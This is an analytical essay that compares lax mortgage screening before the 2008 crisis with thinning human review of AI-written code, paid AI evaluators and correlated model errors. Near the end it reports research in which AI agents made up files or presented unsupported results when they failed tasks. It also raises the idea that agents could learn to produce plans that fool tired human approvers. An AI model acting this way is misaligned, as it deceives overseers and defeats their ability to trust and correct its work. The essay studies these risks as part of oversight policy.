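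Their strongest evidence was that Britain, Spain and Australia also had housing bubbles, despite having mortgage systems very different from the American one. This makes it hard to blame American securitization for the whole rise in house prices.

Wallison (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Wallison argued that other countries had bubbles as large but suffered small losses on housing when the bubbles ended, so the quality of American loans must have made the difference. Wallison blamed US housing policy for pushing Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and others to lower their standards, and counted 27 million subprime or otherwise risky mortgages, about half of the national total.

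The weak point in Wallison's argument is his count of risky loans, which adds Fannie and Freddie loans to subprime loans elsewhere. As Black (2011) points out, the Commission found that the Fannie and Freddie loans classed as risky in this way became delinquent far less often than the subprime loans, so combining them makes the government's share of the problem look larger than it was. Wallison had a better argument when he criticized the majority for relying heavily on opinions witnesses gave after the event.

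### From missed payments to a recession

As house prices fell and more borrowers defaulted, investors began to doubt the senior tranches as well as the junior ones. In July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities and CDOs. The Senate inquiry called these downgrades the most immediate cause of the crisis. This overstates their role, because the same inquiry found that rising delinquencies and falling prices had forced the agencies to act. But because of the downgrades, everyone learned at once that a top rating might not hold.

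The people who lent money against these securities for days or weeks at a time reacted next. Banks had set up conduits that relied on such loans to hold long-term securities. Lenders could not easily tell which conduits held bad tranches, but they could refuse to renew their loans. The economists Daniel Covitz, Nellie Liang and Gustavo Suarez found in a 2013 study that the market for these loans shrank by $350 billion in the last five months of 2007.

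Investment banks were exposed in the same way. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of debts, according to the Commission, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. A 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital, so its lenders had good reason to stop lending at the first sign of trouble. They did so in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase took over the bank with government help.

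Banks that lost their funding had to sell securities, which pushed prices down further. Diamond and Rajan explain in *The Credit Crisis* (2008) how this turned a shortage of cash into a shortage of capital. The Federal Reserve could lend a bank the full value of its securities, but once prices had fallen far enough, that value no longer covered the bank's debts. In July 2008, Merrill Lynch sold CDO tranches with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion, and lent the buyer most of the price.

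In September 2008, ten large US financial institutions failed, nearly failed or had to change their structure. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual in about ten days. Regulators seized the bank on September 25 and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion.

Even healthy banks would then lend only for a day or so. Diamond and Rajan, writing during the panic, conjectured that some banks were afraid of running short of cash, while others were saving it to buy assets cheaply when a competitor failed. Companies that had nothing to do with mortgages found it harder to borrow, and they cut jobs. US unemployment rose from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009.

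The recession officially began in December 2007, nine months before the panic, so the panic did not start it, though it made the recession much worse. Households that had borrowed heavily against their homes might have cut their spending even if every bank had survived.

### Losses inside and outside the contracts

Investors in private mortgage securities had agreed to bear losses, even if they misjudged them. Ospina and Uhlig's figures imply that these investors lost about $313 billion of principal by the end of 2013. Borrowers had also signed contracts, although many did not understand them. By January 2011, about 4 million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another 4.5 million were in the foreclosure process or seriously behind on payments.

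Other people lost money without having agreed to anything, as an oversight externality requires:

| Who was affected | How the loss reached them | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | A nearby foreclosure lowered the value of their homes | About 1 percent per foreclosure at very short distances |
| Taxpayers | The government supported failing firms | $187.5 billion paid to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by the end of 2012, later exceeded by their dividends |
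| Workers | Employers cut jobs in the recession | 26 million people unemployed, underemployed or no longer looking by early 2011 |
| Borrowers elsewhere | Banks cut lending to sound customers too | No single agreed figure |

The estimate for neighbors comes from a 2011 study of two decades of Massachusetts house sales by John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak. Foreclosures are more common in declining areas, so a simple comparison would exaggerate their effect. The researchers therefore compared foreclosures shortly before a house was sold with those shortly after, which could not have affected its price. They estimated that a foreclosure 0.05 miles away (about 260 feet) lowered the price by about 1 percent. At that distance, the owners of ten $200,000 houses would together lose about $20,000.

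Some of that $20,000 is a transfer to later buyers, who pay less for those houses. A foreclosure on a carefully checked loan does the same damage, so the cost of weak screening includes only the foreclosures that better screening would have prevented.

The government got much of its money back, so taxpayers' losses are easy to overstate. But the final bill leaves out risks that the public bore without having to pay. If no bank had bought WaMu, its failure might have used up the whole $45 billion fund that protects US bank deposits, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

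### Estimates of lost output

Economists usually measure the total cost by comparing what the economy produced with a guess at what it would have produced without the crisis. In a 2013 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum estimated that the United States lost between $6 trillion and $14 trillion. This equals 40 to 90 percent of one year's output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed earlier research the same year and gave a range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion.

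The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows whether the economy would eventually return to its old path. If output stays permanently lower, the total loss grows every year instead of leveling off once the economy recovers. The estimates also depend on the assumed growth rate. For an economy that produces $15 trillion a year, assuming that it would have grown by 3 percent a year instead of 2.5 adds about $1.2 trillion to the estimated loss over five years. If growth was already slowing for other reasons, such as an aging population, an estimate based on the old trend overstates the loss caused by the crisis.

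The GAO also reported that households lost $9.1 trillion of home equity between 2005 and 2011. Adding this to the lost output would overstate the total loss, since some of that equity existed only because of the bubble, and lower house prices help people who have yet to buy.

Even the low estimate of lost output, $6 trillion, is about 19 times what investors lost on private mortgage securities. The comparison leaves out losses on loans that banks kept and on those that Fannie and Freddie guaranteed, but these are far too small to close the gap. Most of the damage was therefore far removed from the original loans. However, Atkinson and colleagues assumed that the financial crisis caused the lost output and did not estimate how much weak screening contributed to the crisis, so it would be wrong to call all of the damage an oversight externality.

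### How much weak screening explains

A rough calculation suggests that weak screening had a modest direct effect on losses. After accounting for house prices, Rajan and colleagues' default model still had an unexplained error of 4.9 percentage points for 2005 subprime loans and 6.1 points for 2006 loans. Lenders made about $1.2 trillion of subprime loans in those two years. If weak screening caused all of the unexplained error and each default cost half of the loan, it cost about $34 billion, roughly a tenth of investors' losses on private mortgage securities. The true figure could be higher, because the model counts only defaults within two years and leaves out prime and Alt-A loans. It could also be lower, because something other than weak screening may have caused some of the error.

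But a small loss can have a large effect on a bank with little capital. Suppose a bank has $3 of capital for every $100 of assets. It loses $2 because of weak screening and another $2 because house prices fall, so it fails. It would have survived either loss alone. In one sense, then, weak screening explains all of the failure, and so does the fall in house prices. With $5 of capital, the bank would have survived both losses.

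In testimony to the House, Thomas, one of the dissenting commissioners, described the ten causes in the joint dissent as individually necessary and together sufficient. If that is right, removing any one of them would have prevented the crisis. Each cause would then account for 100 percent of it, and the shares would add up to 1,000 percent, so it may be impossible to give each cause a meaningful percentage. The dissent does not demonstrate that every one of the ten was necessary.

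The causes also affected each other. Easier lending helped push up house prices, as Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found for the 1990s, and high prices hid weak loans. Adjusting for house prices therefore removes some of the effect of weak screening, but without that adjustment, researchers would blame screening for a boom that also happened in countries with different lenders.

Natural experiments don't solve this problem, because they compare loans that went through the same national crash. To measure how much milder the crash would have been if every lender had been more careful, researchers would need similar economies with the same house prices, bank capital and short-term debt but different screening, and no such economies exist.

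On the most defensible reading, weak screening and poor disclosure helped start the losses and made it harder to tell which firms were safe, while thin capital and short-term debt turned those losses into a crisis. Hennessey and colleagues point out that earlier, larger falls in wealth had not brought down the financial system. Better screening would probably have reduced the first losses, but banks that could absorb a 10 percent loss would have protected workers and taxpayers from many other mistakes as well.

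## How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

A company that uses AI to write software or decide on loans will usually say that a person oversees the results. The mortgage record bears on that claim only if the two cases share the features that made weak checking so costly before 2008. The comparison rests on five premises:

1. Checking is costly, and outsiders can't see whether anyone has done it.
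2. A firm that checks less does not bear the whole loss.
3. Other people rely on the output as though someone had checked it.
4. Many firms use the same systems, so their errors coincide.
5. The record that justifies trusting a system dates from a time when people were still checking its work.

The private mortgage market met all five conditions to some degree, although some investors did their own analysis. Shared optimism about house prices probably did more harm than shared software. For AI, the best field evidence comes from software development, where companies record each change to their code and who reviewed it.

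### More code and less review of each change

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A colleague normally reviews each code change before it becomes part of the product.

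| Measure | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes at the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. If 100 changes a month became 310, the number with a written comment from a reviewer would have risen from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed from 11 to about 99. People therefore did more checking in total, but much less per change.

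Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. At the 46 percent rate, a contributor whose output grew by the median amount would still receive about 30 percent more comments in total.

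Greater trust in AI than in colleagues doesn't seem to be why reviewers let AI's work through. At the software company, changes labeled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9 percent more comments after adjusting for author, month and size. In the open-source projects, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. The simplest explanation is that reviewers have too much to read. This differs from the mortgage theory, in which lenders stop checking because someone else will bear the loss, and it calls for a different remedy, since making reviewers bear more of the loss won't give them more time.

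Code quality did not visibly fall at the software company. If lighter review had let through many more bad changes, developers should have had to undo a larger share of changes, but that share fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the idea that less human review soon leads to worse work. However, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it, so a low rate of undone changes could partly reflect the lighter review.

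### What outsiders can see

The company officially measured success by the number of completed changes per developer, which showed the doubling of output but not the change in who was reviewing it. A customer would have known even less. Researchers learned about the decline only because the company gave them its internal records on condition that it not be named.

The same is true of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of these companies use public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Bodkin and colleagues find that no frontier developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI-written work. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

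The comparison with mortgages therefore holds well for outsiders, but less well for managers. When a loan officer didn't call a borrower's employer, there was no record of the omission. A software company can count reviewers' comments, measure how long they spend reviewing and see which changes nobody opened. These records are imperfect, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But a manager can still use them to find out whether review is declining, and could show the evidence to a customer or regulator.

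### Who pays for a missed error

Most companies that use AI keep the results of its work, which is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The software company runs the code its developers write, so it loses money and customers in an outage. Similarly, the New England bank kept its small business loans, and it dropped its bonus scheme once defaults rose. An originator that sold its mortgages within months had much less reason to change how it lent.

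But a company may not bear the whole loss from a failure. Suppose that reviewing a change costs $50 and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would cost the company $30,000 and its customers $40,000. The review is worth $70 to the company and its customers together but only $30 to the company, so the company skips it. This is an oversight externality, and it would exist even if the company knew the odds exactly.

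Incentives inside a company can also differ from the company's interests. A target for the number of completed code changes rewards approving them, much as pay based on loan volume rewarded loan officers for lending. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the target and found little. For example, the median change got larger, whereas developers trying to inflate the count would have split their work into smaller changes. But those tests covered only the people writing code. Among reviewers, the typical number of approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

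The gap between a frontier developer's own losses and the public's could be much larger. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk of severe harm to people who never agreed to bear it. A developer can't pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a worse disaster costs it nothing more. New Century's promises to buy back bad loans failed for the same reason.

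In some uses of AI, the company using the system is easier to hold liable than mortgage originators were before 2008. A bank that refuses someone a loan has to explain why, as Han points out, and an examiner will question the bank even if another company supplied the model. When a mortgage originator went out of business, its liability for the loans it had sold could disappear too. A bank that uses AI on its own customers is more likely to still be in business when someone complains. It is less clear who should pay when an AI system harms a person who is neither its user nor a customer of its user.

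### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system can't inspect how the developer built it, so it may rely on an outside evaluator's approval. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that such evaluations happen mainly when a frontier developer invites or pays for them, and compares this to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the developer can switch to another evaluator.

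As with rating shopping, the risk exists even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each evaluator independently has a 20 percent chance of missing it. A developer that hires three evaluators separately and publishes only the best result has about a 49 percent chance of getting a clean report. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Mortgage buyers had similar control over Clayton's reviews, since they chose which loans it checked and investors generally did not see the results.

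Developers can also present a narrow result as a general endorsement. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The accuracy result did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected people's photographs.

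Credit ratings before 2008 contained useful information, and shopping between agencies probably did less harm than the agencies' shared optimism about house prices and their willingness to match each other's looser standards. Kalkar and colleagues oversimplify when they say that ratings did not reflect actual risk because a bank that couldn't get a AAA rating from one agency went to another. Stopping AI developers from choosing their evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem. Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risk, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so an evaluator with no financial interest could still share a developer's mistaken assumption.

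California and Illinois both passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. In these proposals, an independent verification organization is an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria.

| Law | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | An organization that wants official status as an independent verifier must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. | Designation by 2028 |
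| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state. | By 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year. | From 2028 |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited, and it covers catastrophic risks, not everyday errors such as wrongly refusing someone a loan. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier developers. The strength of that requirement will depend on how the state interprets "financially independent", because an auditor can own no shares in a developer and still depend on it for future business. The summary of the law by Kalkar and colleagues lists no authority responsible for approving auditors. California's approach makes it easier to tell qualified evaluators from unqualified ones, but doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator.

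Ratings also caused problems because regulations rewarded investors for holding highly rated securities. Most AI evaluations carry no such reward yet, but that may be changing. Under a 2026 Connecticut law, the state can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot program, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This benefit could encourage more companies to seek evaluation, but it also gives them a reason to want a pass whether or not the evaluation finds anything useful.

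AI customers can test the product themselves, an advantage that mortgage investors largely lacked. A bank can run a model on a thousand old loan applications for little money, while a pension fund could hardly interview the borrowers in a pool of several thousand loans. But testing works best for common errors, since a buyer would need about 30,000 test cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. The developer may already know of such a failure, so buyers need an evaluator who can see the developer's private records.

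### Shared models and shared mistakes

Errors can coincide because different companies use the same AI model, or because different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for the second cause by measuring how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same answer. If a question has four options and the models choose among the three wrong ones at random, they will agree a third of the time.

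The study finds that models' errors are correlated. The correlation is substantially higher among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and it is also higher among more accurate models. Some of this agreement is harmless, because any good model may choose a wrong answer that is close to the right one. But the result matters for companies that use one model to check another.

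Suppose an AI model makes a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 code changes. A reviewer that misses 20 percent of mistakes lets 1 through. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, it might miss 60 percent and let 3 through. Adding another reviewer with those blind spots would barely help. CDOs had the same weakness, because the mortgage bonds they pooled lost value together when house prices fell nationally.

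The two main mortgage programs show that shared use is easier to document than shared failure. If many lenders came to depend on the same few AI companies, one update could change all their decisions on the same day. Han predicts this but does not test it. The evidence from mortgages suggests some caution about the size of the effect, since sharing Loan Prospector raised the correlation of house prices between counties only slightly.

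A shared system can also make a mistake easier to repair. When a developer fixes a faulty model, every company that uses it can benefit at once, whereas nobody could take back the mortgages issued in 2006. The fix doesn't remove bad code the old version has already written or reverse its loan refusals, so it helps most if someone finds the problem early.

### A track record that includes human checking

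Default models failed partly because they learned from loans that people had screened more carefully than later loans. The software company's low rate of undone changes has the same weakness. People still reviewed 68 percent of changes at the end of the study, and they may have caught problems that would otherwise have raised the rate. The low rate is evidence that AI and people worked well together, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped using human reviewers.

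The company also can't find this out just by looking at the changes it had started to let through after an AI review alone. If these were mostly simple, their good record is weak evidence of how AI review alone would handle difficult ones. A company could learn more by removing human review from a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing the results.

Feedback comes faster in software than in mortgage lending. A mistake that crashes a program can show up within hours, while a bad mortgage can take years to default, so a company is less likely to go years without noticing a decline in the quality of its software. Security flaws are more like bad mortgages, because a flaw may do no harm until an attacker finds it.

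Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human checking also gets worse with time. They focus on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A user who keeps approving an agent's requests stops reading them closely and gradually loses the skills needed to spot a mistake. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that look convincing to a tired person. The approval record would still look excellent, but it would be weaker evidence that the plans were sound.

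The argument is plausible, but some steps have stronger evidence than others. Users' own reports and older research on automation both provide evidence of approval fatigue. Bodkin and colleagues describe a randomized study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. But some of the evidence on mental decline comes from people writing essays, and Mitchell and colleagues raise the training loop as a possibility without demonstrating it. They reject the reply that people will adapt, as they did with search engines, partly because an agent takes actions instead of only returning results for a user to judge. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

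A record can also become outdated when the model changes. Han refitted a simple credit model on more data and applied the old and new versions to 1,937 applications. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but 23 decisions changed. The old version scored one applicant at 0.558, above the 0.55 cutoff for refusal. The new version scored the same applicant at 0.549, which would have sent the application to a person. Someone investigating the refusal with only the new model could not reproduce or explain it.

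Keeping a copy of the old model solves that problem, but a company that rents its AI over the internet may not be able to keep one. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each changed three decisions, though not the same three. Every changed decision was more cautious, so the newer versions may well have been better. The tests are small, but they show that a model's average performance can remain good after an update even if the reasons for refusing a particular person no longer hold.

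### When AI checks better than people

The fall in human review would matter less if AI reviewers were better than people, as lending software was on mortgages and car loans. Suppose people review 89 percent of code changes and catch 30 percent of the defects in them, while an AI tool reviews 84 percent and catches 40 percent. People then find about 27 percent of all defects, and the tool finds about 34 percent. These catch rates are invented, because He and colleagues did not measure how accurate the company's AI reviewers were.

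Many developers use AI to assist their code review rather than replace it. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 89 percent said they checked whether AI comments were valid. Only 13 to 23 percent had AI generate comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers often turned to AI review because they had too many changes to read. The results do not support the idea that AI review solves this problem.

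Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. That seems too strict for ordinary software, because human review has never met that standard either. A fairer test is whether AI catches more mistakes than the hurried people who would otherwise do the review. Requiring proof first makes more sense for frontier AI research, where mistakes could affect a future model's behavior and be hard to reverse.

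AI may also hide its failures, which a mortgage program could not do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents made up files or presented unsupported results when they could not complete a task. In the closest case from lending, the European loan officers re-entered applicants' data until the program approved the loans. The program's accuracy on honest inputs was little protection against this. A reviewer's average accuracy may be equally misleading when the AI under review learns what the reviewer tends to miss.

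### No single market to spread the losses

Mortgage losses spread partly because one bank's forced sales lowered the value of other banks' assets. No comparable market connects AI mistakes. A bug at one company does not reduce the value of another company's code, and if two firms make the same error, their losses may stay separate.

This is a strong reason not to predict a repeat of 2008. If lenders all used the same model and it underestimated defaults, their losses could spread through the financial system as they did in 2008, but the main danger would come from thin capital and short-term debt. Outside finance, mistakes could spread through software itself, because many products may include the same faulty component. Bodkin and colleagues also warn that flaws in AI research can carry over into the models it produces, where they may be hard to detect. The mortgage evidence is of little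 use for estimating how large the losses from such mistakes could be.

### Lessons that carry over

Both cases offer good support for **making checking observable**. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac audited the loans they bought, which may have helped protect screening in their part of the market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that inspects the work of public companies' auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want similar inspections of AI evaluators.

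Companies could test their reviewers by planting known errors in an AI system's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who finds 5 of 20 planted errors is probably missing many real ones too. Bodkin and colleagues propose that outside auditors question staff about AI-written research without letting them use AI to answer. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such project. If they don't understand 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier developer. Counting reviewers' comments or the minutes they spend would take less effort, but reviewers could easily learn to leave pointless comments.

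**Keeping some of the risk** has the most direct evidence from a reform, since commercial mortgages seem to have improved under the Dodd-Frank Act's risk retention rule. An AI company could keep some of the risk by accepting liability for part of its customers' losses. A refund would often be too little, because a vendor that returns a $1,000 fee after a customer loses $100,000 bears only 1 percent of the loss. Retained risk also can't correct an honest mistake, such as that of the banks that kept their top-rated CDO tranches because they wrongly believed they were safe. It is most useful where a company knows how to check its work but saves money by not doing so.

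Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators. They cite the fees that public companies pay to support the body overseeing auditors, but those fees are a better precedent for funding an inspector of evaluators than for assigning evaluators. US drug regulation is a closer precedent, because companies pay fees toward the government's review of a drug but can't choose a different reviewer. Stein and colleagues studied nine industries and found that public bodies generally did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm and claims were expensive to verify. Their study describes how those industries arrange their audits and doesn't establish which arrangement works best.

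**Retesting after behavior changes** follows from the failure of default models. The change might be a new version of the AI, a new bonus scheme, or a fall in the share of work that people review. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Such a rule could have helped Moody's in 2007, when it kept most of its Aaa ratings in place for months after the market collapsed.

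In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including by validating them regularly. This is the closest precedent for AI oversight among past reforms, but the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Han would require fresh approval whenever an AI system changes materially. The test for that approval also has to check more than whether the system gives consistent answers. In one of Han's experiments, a small model gave identical answers every time it saw the same 32 credit applications, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the credit model had refused.

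**Using diverse systems** has the weakest support from past reforms. Removing credit ratings from federal rules reduced the official role of a few agencies' opinions but did not create a variety of better ones. Insurance regulators replaced ratings of residential mortgage securities with a single firm's estimates.

The case for diversity therefore rests mainly on theory and on the correlated errors of AI models. A company can at least avoid having a model check code written by another model from the same developer. That may not be enough, since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes even when different developers built them. A human reviewer or an ordinary software test may be worth keeping even if it catches fewer errors overall, as long as it catches the ones that every AI model misses.
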